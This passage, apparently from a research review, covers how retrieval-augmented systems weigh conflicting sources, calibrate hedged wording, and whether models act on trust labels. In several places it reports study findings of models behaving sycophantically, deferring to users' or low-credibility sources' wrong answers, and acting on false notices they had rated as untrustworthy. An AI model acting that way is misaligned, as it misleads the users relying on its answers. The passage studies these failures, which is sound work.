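Here e_j is the evidence score for answer j, M is the number of candidate answers, b_j is the belief in answer j, and u is the ignorance. With two candidates, a passage that scores 8 for X and 0 for Y gives a belief of 0.8 in X and an ignorance of 0.2. An off-topic passage scores close to zero for both, so the ignorance is close to 1.

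Suppose source A gives 0.8 to X, source B gives 0.5 to Y, and the rest of each is ignorance. The system multiplies each part of A by each part of B:

- A's belief in X and B's ignorance: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which supports X.
- A's ignorance and B's belief in Y: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, which supports Y.
- Ignorance in both: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.
- A's belief in X and B's belief in Y: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which is conflict.

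Fusion rules differ in how they handle the conflict. Dempster's original rule discards it and scales up what remains so that it adds to 1. Full transfer, which follows a rule by Ronald Yager, moves all of it to ignorance. EvidentialRAG moves an adjustable share to ignorance, 60% by default, and divides the rest in proportion to the support for X and Y.

| Rule | X | Y | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
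| Standard Dempster | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| EvidentialRAG's default | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Full transfer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The final ignorance determines how the writing model, Llama 3 70B, should respond. Below 0.35 it answers directly, from 0.35 up to 0.65 it explains that the sources disagree, and at 0.65 or above it declines to give a definite answer. With the default setting, the example falls just below 0.35, so the model would give X as the answer without mentioning Y. With full transfer, it would report the disagreement.

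A belief value is a lower bound on a probability, not the probability itself. Under full transfer, the belief in X is 0.40, but the ignorance of 0.50 could also belong to X, so its probability could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90. Software that translated 0.40 into "probably not X" would misreport X, the better-supported answer.

Hossain and colleagues tested the system on questions from the standard RAG benchmark CRAG for which the retrieved passages were unreliable or contradictory. They compared the system with ordinary RAG and with Corrective RAG, which checks the quality of the search results and tries to repair them.

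| System | Answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | Conflicts handled properly | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% |

Handling a conflict properly meant acknowledging it, summarising both sides and not overcommitting, as the model is instructed to do in the middle setting. Calibration error was 0.122, compared with 0.154 for Corrective RAG. The two systems were about equally accurate on ordinary CRAG questions, so the extra caution did little to reduce accuracy there.

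The instructions to the writer seem to matter more than the exact fusion rule, since even a good uncertainty score is of limited use if it doesn't change how the model writes. Full transfer did about as well as the default, with errors in 35.2% of answers. The figure rose to 47.2% when Hossain and colleagues removed the conflict-preserving fusion, and to 54.1% when they removed the routing.

However, the evaluator measures only how clearly a passage supports an answer. It treats all passages as equally reliable, which Hossain and colleagues list among the system's limitations. All three footbridge documents state a year outright, so suppose each gets a belief of 0.8 in its year. Because the default rule combines passages one at a time, their order changes the result. If the city record comes first or second, 2021 gets a belief of 0.71 and ignorance is only 0.22, so the model would state 2021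 without reporting the dispute. If the city record comes last, ignorance is 0.47 and the model would report the dispute.

The fusion also counts a copy as new evidence. A second blog with a belief of 0.5 in 2021 raises the combined belief to 0.75, even if its author copied the first blog. The Z-number system's formula, designed for independent sources, would raise it to 0.67.

Discounting could account for reliability by shrinking a source's beliefs and moving the difference to ignorance. *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning* (2025) sets the discount partly from each source's squared error on training examples with known answers, a measure much like the Brier score. With two possible years, a source rated 0.5 is no better than chance, so its belief should shrink to zero. Multiplying the belief by 2r − 1, where r is the source's rating, does this, and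 leaves 0.8 for the city record and 0.2 for each blog if they state their years outright. EvidentialRAG's default rule then gives 2019 a belief of about 0.61 and 2021 about 0.1, whatever order the sources are combined in. Ignorance is about 0.3, so the model would still state 2019 without mentioning the blogs. To get the full footbridge answer, the software therefore has to pass along the opposing sources as well as the score.

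### When the documents contradict the model

The model's own memory is another source, and systems usually have a fixed policy for it, such as always believing the documents. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove that any fixed policy does worse than it could in some settings. They score a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0. If π is the share of cases where the answer in the documents is right, a fixed policy's average score is

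S(π) = π · S(1) + (1 − π) · S(0)

where S(1) is its score when the documents are right and S(0) its score when they are wrong. This is a straight line. A system that knew π could switch to whichever policy is best at that value, so the best possible score follows the highest line at each point. That makes a curve that bends upwards, and no fixed policy can match it everywhere unless the same policy is always best.

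Suppose a policy of trusting the documents scores 70 points out of 100 when the documents are right and −65 when they are wrong, roughly as such methods did in Pham and Tran's tests. Its average score is about 57 if nine in ten documents are right, but about −31 if only one in four is. Never answering would score 0 in both cases, so it would be the better policy in the second.

AdaCAD, an earlier method, measures how far the documents shift the model's prediction of the next word, and amplifies the documents' influence more when the shift is larger. This measure can detect a conflict but can't show which side is right, because it is symmetric and has the same value whether the documents or the model is correct.

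To test this, Pham and Tran built GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the facts in the prompt, which come from Wikidata. One version has the correct facts, another lacks a fact needed for the answer, a third replaces the correct answer with a wrong one, and a fourth contains both answers. When the facts were wrong, AdaCAD's weight was nearly the same whether or not the model could answer correctly without them, averaging 0.375 when it could and 0.367 when it couldn't.

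In 267 cases where a Llama model knew the answer but the prompt contradicted it, the ordinary model answered wrongly 20% of the time, and the model using AdaCAD did so 70% of the time. AdaCAD also had the best score of any method when the facts in the prompt were right, because it pushes the model towards the documents whether they are right or wrong.

Pham and Tran's own system keeps the evidence from the two sides separate. It first asks the model six times for relevant facts of its own and records each as a note. Facts that the model knows tend to come up every time, while guesses come up only sometimes. A small trained network uses this count and other clues to estimate how likely each note is to be true. The model then sees the notes, with hedges, next to the documents, and reports what each side supports. Finally, a separate classifier gives each candidate answer a probability P and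 adjusts it for the operator's stated π:

logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

Logit is the logarithm of the odds, and π₀ is the share of documents in the classifier's training data that are right, here 0.25. The adjustment applies only to answers from the documents. If such an answer has P = 0.40 and the operator knows that 75% of the documents are right, its odds rise ninefold and its probability becomes 0.86. The system gives the most likely answer if that answer's probability is above one half, and otherwise declines to answer.

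The notes' hedges reflect how useful each note is as well as how likely it is to be true. A note with an even chance of being true is presented with a confidence of 0.67 if it would help answer the question and 0.20 if it is peripheral. This may help a model decide what to use, but it would mislead a person who read 0.67 as the chance that the note is true.

The scores below are percentages of correct answers minus percentages of wrong ones:

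| Test | Model | Pham and Tran's system | Best or notable alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | Qwen | 45.3 | 29.4 |
| GRACE | Llama | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| ClashEval | Llama | −29.1 | −9.5 (ignores the document) |
| Housing Statute QA | Qwen | 2.0 | 11.4 (ordinary model) |

On GRACE, the system's lead was largest when many of the facts were wrong. It disappeared when nearly all were right, because following the documents is then the best policy. The notes mattered most, and removing them lowered performance by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama. Because Pham and Tran had also developed the system on GRACE questions, they ran two tests outside GRACE with preregistered hypotheses.

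Most of the documents in ClashEval were deliberately altered to be wrong. The system did better there than several methods that control how much a model relies on documents, but its score was negative, so it would have done better by never answering. The classifier had been trained only on database facts, and on these passages it assigned an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. The operator's setting was also too high, at 0.25 when only about 11% of the documents were right. On questions about housing law, the model was wrong 60% of the time, so its notes could add little.

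The notes would probably add little for the footbridge either. The adjustable prior, π, is the useful part for source trust. Pham and Tran use one value for a whole deployment, but an operator could set π higher for the city record than for a blog, which would bring source ratings directly into the calculation. They didn't test this, and the ClashEval result shows that even an exact adjustment can't correct badly calibrated probabilities.

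### From a number to a word

Once the software has a probability, it still has to change the sentence. In medicine, a common starting point is the type of study behind a claim. Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, describe SCEPTER, a system that extracts claims from research abstracts and recommends treatments. A language model first scores how sound each claim's method appears. The system then multiplies that score by a weight for the type of study:

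| Type of study | Weight |
|---|---|
| Meta-analysis, which pools several studies | 1.00 |
| Systematic review | 0.95 |
| Randomised trial | 0.90 |
| Cohort or other observational study | 0.70 |
| Case-control study | 0.60 |
| Cross-sectional study | 0.55 |
| Case series, which describes several patients | 0.40 |
| Case report, which describes one patient | 0.35 |
| Opinion of an expert | 0.25 |
| Type not identified | 0.60 |

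An expert's opinion therefore can't score above 0.25, however confident it sounds. But a study the model fails to classify gets 0.60, more than a case series it recognises, so a vague abstract can score higher than a clear one.

SCEPTER uses these scores to select claims, but the labels users see come from a simpler rule. A recommendation is "Strong" if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support it, "Moderate" if the support is mostly observational, and "Weak" if it is mostly case reports or opinion. The rule is easy to check, but it doesn't require the studies to be independent, so a trial and a meta-analysis that includes it could count as two. The system merges claims with nearly identical wording and keeps all their citations, but that doesn't show whether the papers share data.

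Five psychologists rated the recommendations for 150 student counselling cases and gave them average marks of 4.5 to 5 out of 5 on every question, including 4.8 for trustworthiness. The test shows that specialists liked the labels, but nobody checked whether claims labelled "Strong" were true more often than the others.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) start from a probability and look for words that match it. Their system retrieves hedges rather than documents. To build a dictionary of hedges, they collected expressions from three large models, inserted each one into a range of statements and asked three smaller models how confident the result sounded. Each expression got a range of scores, since people read the same phrase differently.

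The system first estimates how confident the model is and corrects that estimate using questions with known answers. It then finds the five dictionary entries that best match the result and gives them to another model, which rewrites the sentence. On questions like those it had trained on, this cut the gap between how confident the wording sounded and how often the answers were right by up to 58%. It also did better than asking a model to hedge or giving it the number without the dictionary, so looking up the words seems worthwhile.

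The "readers" in these tests were language models, though Yeh and colleagues checked them against human ratings. They also point out that the wording can only be as good as the confidence estimate behind it. Their best estimate came from asking the model the same question 20 times and counting how often it gave the same answer. If the prompt contains one blog post, the model might answer 2021 all 20 times, and the system would choose a confident phrase even though the source is rated 0.6. To reflect source trust, the dictionary would have to start from the claim's calculated probability instead, which would be an easy change but one they didn't test.

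Medicine also has a human precedent. GRADE, a system that many medical reviewers use, rates the certainty of the evidence for each result as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers consider bias in the studies, inconsistent results, imprecision, unpublished findings and how directly the evidence applies. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020), in *GRADE guidelines 26*, match these ratings to standard wording:

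| Certainty | Wording for a moderate effect |
|---|---|
| High | X reduces falls |
| Moderate | X probably reduces falls |
| Low | X may reduce falls |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain |

Separate words in the same sentence give the size of the effect, as in "may result in a large reduction" or "reduces falls slightly", which keeps the strength of the claim separate from its content. A RAG system could likewise put "probably" before 2019 without making the date vaguer. Cochrane EPOC's *How to report the effects of an intervention* also tells reviewers to avoid unqualified statements unless certainty is high, though it notes that "probably" and "may" mean different things to different people.

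Santesso and colleagues based their wording on workshops and a survey of 110 people, mostly specialists in research methods. They asked whether the statements were acceptable, not what readers took them to mean. They had planned to revise any statement that more than 40% found unacceptable, but they kept "the evidence suggests" as an option for low certainty even though 57% had rejected it.

The precedent only partly supports automation. GRADE's software generates sentences from the ratings, but users can edit them, and Santesso and colleagues warn that fully automatic wording produces monotonous text. When a rating is on the border between two levels, reviewers can also choose the wording for either one, which a fixed table of hedges can't do. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) had an agent follow GRADE's hierarchy of evidence and record its certainty, but the agent was writing marking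 schemes for medical questions, so they didn't test how it would word an answer.

In the footbridge example, 2019 has a probability of 0.80 if the blogs are independent, which is the top of the range that US intelligence analysts call "likely". If one blog copied the other, the probability is 0.86, which is above that range. In a borderline case like this, the wording would depend on whether one blog copied the other, which the software may be unable to establish.

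### Arithmetic on guessed ratings

Critics can reply that 0.80 looks like a measurement when it is really a calculation from guesses. Somebody had to decide that the city deserved 0.9 and the blogs 0.6, and multiplying makes small mistakes larger. The table shows how the probability of 2019 changes with the ratings:

| City record | Each blog | Blogs independent | One blog copied |
|---|---|---|---|
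| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Changing each rating by 0.05 can move the result by almost 0.2, and changing each by 0.1 can reverse it. Few ratings are accurate enough to rule this out. If someone checks ten of a source's dates and finds nine correct, the 95% confidence interval for its true reliability runs from about 0.60 to 0.98. With 90 correct out of 100, it narrows to about 0.83 to 0.94.

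Some ratings aren't probabilities. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30, which is reasonable for ranking search results. But in the rule for two rival years, a source rated 0.50 has no effect, and one rated 0.30 makes whichever year it supports less likely. An AI-generated page that gave 2019, for example, would count as evidence against 2019. Using ranking scores in this formula will give precise but badly wrong answers.

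One response is to use the score only for choosing what to do next. *CLEAR* (2026), a medical system, compares answers from a model's memory, a curated collection and a fresh search, then decides whether to keep one of them or search for more evidence. It attaches a confidence signal to that decision but doesn't treat the signal as a calibrated probability. This avoids false precision but gives no basis for choosing between "may" and "probably" when wording a claim.

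Source ratings are guesses, so a probability calculated from them isn't accurate to two decimal places, but the other approaches have the same problem. A filter that discards sources rated below 0.7 relies on the same guesses, and a model given "reliability 0.6" has to interpret that number somehow. An explicit calculation at least shows how much the guesses affect the result. The software can repeat the calculation over a plausible range of ratings, with and without assuming that sources copied each other, and use a hedge such as "probably" only if it fits most of the results. It can also compare past probabilities with what turned out to be true, and correct the ratings if claims given a probability of 0.8 were right only 60% of the time.

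For the footbridge, "probably 2019" fits the first three rows of the table reasonably well, though it is a little strong for 0.62. If the ratings could be as close as 0.80 and 0.70, the software can't determine which year is more likely without knowing whether one blogger copied the other. In that case, it should give both years, name the sources and leave out "probably".

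## Do models act on the trust cues they recognise?

Suppose the prompt gives the city record a reliability of 0.9 and each blog 0.6, and the model can correctly identify the higher-rated source. It may still answer 2021 because two of the three passages give that year. Labels in the prompt can be enough only if the model uses the ratings when it answers. If it doesn't, the operator has to train the model or use one of the other three approaches, all of which take more work.

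An experimenter has to measure whether a model recognises trust cues separately from whether it uses them. A model that picks the wrong year may have misread the sources' trust ratings, in which case clearer labels could help, or it may have read them correctly and given them no weight, in which case clearer labels alone probably won't.

### Swapping two track records

*What Counts as Evidence?* contains the most direct test. Zhang and colleagues wrote 500 short fictional scenarios and gave them to 13 models. In one scenario, a trusted record shows a binder in one of two cabinets at 10:00. Two observers later disagree about where it is, and the prompt shows whether each observer's eight earlier reports were correct. One was right seven times and the other four times. The experimenters then swap the two track records and change nothing else.

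They ask the model two questions in separate requests, so that one answer can't influence the other. The first is which observer has the better record, and the second is which location the evidence supports better. If A and B are the two locations, the effect of the swap is

Δ = Pr(model picks B | B's observer has the better record) − Pr(model picks B | A's observer has the better record)

A model that always follows the better record gets 100 points, and a model whose choices don't depend on the records gets 0. The table shows results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows how much the models' choices shifted when the experimenters changed only which report came first on the page.

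| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |

All seven models can identify the better source, but the extent to which they act on that ranges from not at all to completely. Misreading the records doesn't explain the low scores, because the effect was still 0.7 points when Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better record both times. Some models do recover the records only roughly, though. In a related test, Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99% of the time but gave both exact counts correctly only 54.5% of the time, which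 is accurate enough for choosing a source but not for calculating a probability.

The disputed scenarios have no single right answer, so a high score isn't necessarily a good one. By the odds rule for combining sources, a report from an observer who is right seven times in eight favours the reported location by 7 to 1, while a report from one who is right half the time doesn't change the odds. But the trusted 10:00 record had already put the binder in one of the two cabinets, and each later report in this test gives only part of the binder's identifying number, so it might concern a different binder. A model that sticks with the 10:00 record could therefore be reasoning sensibly. This doesn't explain the choices of Qwen3.5-27B, which depended heavily on which report came first.

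The test also makes the model choose between two options, which hides changes in its confidence. A model whose confidence in B rises from 0.45 to 0.55 shows an effect of 100 points, while a rise from 0.55 to 0.95 shows none. The result is therefore strong evidence that a label could make GPT-6 Sol put 2019 first, but no evidence that the label would make it write "probably".

Models also differ in how they treat copied reports. Zhang and colleagues had two messengers deliver two reports, based on either the same observation or two separate ones. Whether the reports shared an origin changed GPT-5.4's choices by 75 points, although that model hardly reacted to track records. It changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 27. In another test of independence, arranged differently, the effect was 70 points for GPT-5.4, under 1 for GPT-6 Sol and 55 for Claude Opus 4.7. A model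 that discounts a copied blog in one prompt may therefore not do so in another. A formula outside the model would treat the copy the same way every time, if someone had identified it as a copy.

### What a better prompt can do

Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the track records. They added text just before the final question, without any new evidence, and measured the effect of the swap again on all 500 scenarios:

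| Text added | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Organised facts and a rule for weighing them | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule instructs the model to consider each source's past reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened. It also states that repeated reports of the same evidence don't confirm each other. It doesn't specify which answer to give.

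For the two larger models, repeating the facts helped, organising them added little, and the rule made the biggest difference. Putting only "reliability 0.6" above a blog post may therefore leave out the most useful part, which is telling the model what to do with the rating. Repeating the ratings next to the question should help too. The added text also made the larger models depend much less on which report came first, and none of the three models made a mistake when a later trusted record settled the matter.

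The 9B model's use of track records never changed, although the rule made it respond more to whether reports came from separate observations. The case for training or for a method outside the model is stronger for small models like this one. The experimenters tried these prompt additions only on Qwen, so it is unknown how far the results apply to other model families.

### When the label is a number

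A RAG label can simply state how often a source is right, rather than list past reports. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested labels of this kind on multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They asked each question on its own, then added a sentence saying that a source with 20%, 50% or 90% accuracy had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option.

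| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Switching is always a mistake here if we look only at the correct answers, but the model can't know that. Suppose a model's confidence in its own answer is p, a source with reliability r names a different one, and all wrong answers are equally likely. The model should switch if

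r(1 − p) > p(1 − r)

which simplifies to r > p. In other words, it should follow the source when the source is right more often than the model expects to be. On these questions, the models answered only 43% to 59% correctly without help, so they should often have been less than 90% sure, and the 90% source should have changed many more answers than the 20% source. Gemma's pattern looks roughly right. Qwen followed a source that is usually wrong as often as one that is usually right, so it seems to have reacted to the suggestion and ignored the number. GPT-5.4 ignored the number too, but it seldom took the suggestion.

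Newer models do better. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran a similar test with the same three accuracy levels on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, reported in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* All four models adopted the source's answer more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source gave different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's. This is useful for a RAG system because a user who asks about the footbridge may already believe it closed in 2021.

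The models still differed a lot in how easily the prompt could change their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a credible source's answer 98% of the time and a user's answer 78% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 27% and 21%. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggested answer was right, so Opus 5 was rejecting correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

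Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs, is partly the same behaviour as learning from a reliable source. When they told models not to defer to the user, the models also became less responsive to credible sources. Setting 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy to zero in two small open models also made them less willing to accept corrections from experts and reference works. A developer who trains a model to defer less to its users could therefore make it less sensitive to trust labels without noticing.

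These tests count changed answers, but Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) measured confidence in *From Evidence to Belief*, using the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They gave a model evidence for the correct answer to a science question and varied how strong the evidence seemed, for example by crediting it to a respected authority or to an anonymous post. The models generally stated more confidence when the evidence seemed stronger, but the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers didn't rise in the same way. A system that uses those probabilities to measure a model's confidence could therefore miss the effect of a label.

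In some cases, the weaker source led to more correct answers and better calibration than the stronger one. We can infer little from this about whether the models discounted weak sources by the right amount, because both versions of the evidence contained the correct answer. If an anonymous post is always right, a model should trust it fully. A proper test would require weak sources that are wrong more often.

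### One doubtful source and nothing else

A model can compare two conflicting sources, but it has nothing to compare a lone blog post with. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found in *The SMeL Test* that this makes a large difference. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of different websites, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan-fiction site. They gave each document a matching web address and prompted the model being tested to ignore untrustworthy sources.

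There were three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contained the answer, and the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different answers. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document. These are the error rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction and the reliable one, if any, was from *Britannica*:

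| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Conflict with *Britannica* | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Summary of both | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons through a problem before answering, nearly always chose the encyclopedia over the story when they disagreed. But it almost always repeated the story's figure when no other source answered the question, and it used material from the story in about half of its summaries. All the models could identify the better sources when asked directly.

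Gemini's notes show how a model can stop following a warning over the course of a longer answer. In one case, Gemini wrote early on that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the story only if another source supported it. It then described a grant programme that appeared only in the story, cautiously at first and finally by name.

In the first task, any response except abstaining counts as an error. That is fair when the source is fan fiction, but when it is a local blog, "One blog gives 2021" would often be more useful than "I don't know". So the test doesn't show how often models would properly attribute a doubtful claim. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may well do better.

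A more recent experiment suggests that models still don't reliably act on the trust cues they recognise. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on false notices, such as a demand for payment or a change of meeting place. Each model rated the notice's credibility from 1 to 7, and a simulated user then asked it to act on the notice. Gemini-3.6-Flash acted on 27% of the notices it had rated 3 or lower, and Qwen3-14B acted on 99%. The user's request explains part of this, because models are trained to do what users ask. A RAG system that only answers questions puts less pressure on them.

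Asking for the rating still helped. Without that step, the models acted on false notices 15 percentage points more often on average. A RAG prompt could likewise ask the model to assess each source before it answers, which adds little overhead. A general warning about misinformation was less selective. It reduced the share of false notices that Gemini acted on from 29% to 7%, but also reduced Gemini's success on genuine notices from 89% to 48%.

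These results weaken the case for labels most when there is only one source. Filtering would prevent the fan-fiction error, while outside calculation works better for a weak source that is still worth mentioning.

### Saying it twice

In the original footbridge example, the blogs have an advantage that has nothing to do with reliability, because the prompt contains their date twice. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured how much this matters in 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, company or event that differed in one fact, and asked which version was right. They compared the probability of each answer with and without the name of a source above each table:

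SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

A positive value means that naming the sources made the model favour the version in table A. The sources were invented as well, so the models couldn't rely on the reputation of a real newspaper.

When each side had one table, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. This order would work fairly well for a RAG system in the footbridge case, but it would put a careless agency ahead of an expert blogger.

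Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against a rival claim from social media and presented that claim in three ways:

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two tables, each from a different user | 33.9 points |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 points |
| Two tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |

In the first and third cases, every model switched to the social media version. In the second, they stayed with the government's. The models were therefore reacting to how many times the claim appeared and hardly at all to how many people made it, so a user who posts the same thing twice could outweigh an official record.

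This strengthens the case for preparing the documents before the model reads them. For example, the indexing program can merge two copies of a blog post into one passage that names both blogs, which removes the repetition and keeps the attribution. But real copies are rarely identical, and Schuster and colleagues warn against removing duplicates without considering their sources.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, repetition mattered less for most models. Delivering the same report twice changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points and GPT-5.4's by 3, but it changed Claude Opus 4.7's by 17 and GPT-6 Sol's by 23, in opposite directions. These models are newer than the ones Schuster and colleagues tested, and the prompts identified the original observation behind each report. Schuster and colleagues' tables named the users but not their sources. Stating that two blogs share an origin may therefore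 prevent much of the problem in many models, if the system can detect the shared origin.

An instruction to judge the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped Schuster and colleagues' models, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training worked better. The researchers kept one copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, unchanged as a teacher, T, and trained a second copy, S, to minimise

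L = 0.2 · KL(T(u) ‖ S(u)) + 0.8 · KL(T(u) ‖ S(r))

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The prompt u has one table on each side, and r is the same prompt with one table repeated. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer r as the teacher answered u.

A student model was trained on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and individuals, then tested on government and social media sources, with a prompt that told it to consider credibility. When a repeated claim without a source competed with a government claim, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. This is good evidence for training, because the improvement carried over to types of source the model wasn't trained on.

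The training makes a model consistent, but not necessarily right. The student copies the teacher's preferences, including bad ones. It might also learn to discount a second blog whose author checked the date independently, since the training examples only ever repeat a table.

The models' answers about credibility did not reliably match these preferences. Schuster and colleagues asked each model which source type was more credible in each of 15 pairs. In 38 of the 195 combinations of model and pair, the model named one type as more credible but favoured the other when the sources conflicted. An operator who wants to know how a model treats blogs should therefore test it on conflicting documents rather than ask it.

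### Evidence that can't be right

Trust labels describe sources, but sometimes the reason for doubt is in the document itself. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) studies statistics that can't be correct. In one scenario, an analyst estimates that a company keeps 75% of its customers, based on a sample of 2,400, and reports a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, so the reported one is nearly 60 times too narrow.

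The experimenters put such claims into a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting figures, and asked six models for their own estimate. They measured the analyst's influence as

S = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the others. If the analyst says 49%, the others average 82% and the model answers 53%, then S is 0.88, which means that the model has moved most of the way to the analyst.

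Describing a sensible method raised the analyst's influence, and adding valid statistics raised it further. Impossible statistics produced about 74% of that further increase. Yet when the models reviewed the analyst's claim on its own, they usually spotted at least the easiest flaw.

The 74% is an average over three scenarios with quite different results. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5. The last three columns give the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence on the estimate, which would be 25% if the model treated all four equally.

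| Scenario | Spots the flaw in isolation | No statistics | Valid | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising returns | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention scenario, the analyst had no more influence with impossible statistics than with none, which is how a careful reader would treat them. In the advertising scenario, the model rarely recognised the flaw, so it could not act on it. Only the disease scenario clearly shows a model failing to act on a flaw it can recognise. The flaw there was a correlation too high for the quality of the measurements, and a model that doesn't check for this would treat the higher correlation as better evidence. Four of the other five models also recognised this flaw on its own at least 75% of the time, yet still gave the analyst slightly more influence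 with the impossible figure than with the valid one.

The models' written reasoning shows the same problem. Even in the retention scenario, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval only 12% to 29% of the time. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of cases. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one interval suspicious and then decided to give the analyst significant weight.

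Pradhan and Goley looked for the cause inside two open models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal numbers as input, to separate valid from impossible statistics in one scenario, and tested it on another. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the claim stood alone, the probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88 for the two models, but in the four-source chat they fell to 0.52 and 0.56. A probe for whether the method suited the task still scored 0.83 and 0.92 in the chat. These results suggest that, in the chat, the models' internal numbers still encode whether a text appears methodologically sound but no longer encode whether its statistics are possible, though a simple probe could miss information stored in a more complicated form.

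Pradhan and Goley also tried three instructions. Asking the models to think critically had almost no effect. Asking them to check the statistics, or giving them a list of the exact checks to make, reduced the influence of impossible statistics on some models but also reduced that of valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket doubt, which seems a little harsh for the strongest models. With the checklist, the measured influence on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones. But the checklist did little or nothing useful for three of the six models, and nobody running a real system would know in advance which flaws to list.

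A reliability label wouldn't help here either, because a source rated 0.9 can still publish an impossible interval. Since models find these flaws more easily in isolation, it is better to check each document separately and pass on the result. This favours both methods that read documents one at a time before the model writes and separate software that checks claims afterwards. The checker would have to name a specific flaw, because the models in this study criticised every claim they reviewed, including the valid ones.

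### Why the results differ

Some of the apparent contradictions arise because the experiments measured different things. Schuster and colleagues, whose test could detect small shifts in probability, found that source names influence every model they tested, including several Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues, who counted only changes in the final choice, found almost no effect of track records on newer Qwen models. Gemma-3-4B's preference for government sources over social media was just 3.4 points before training, which would rarely change an answer.

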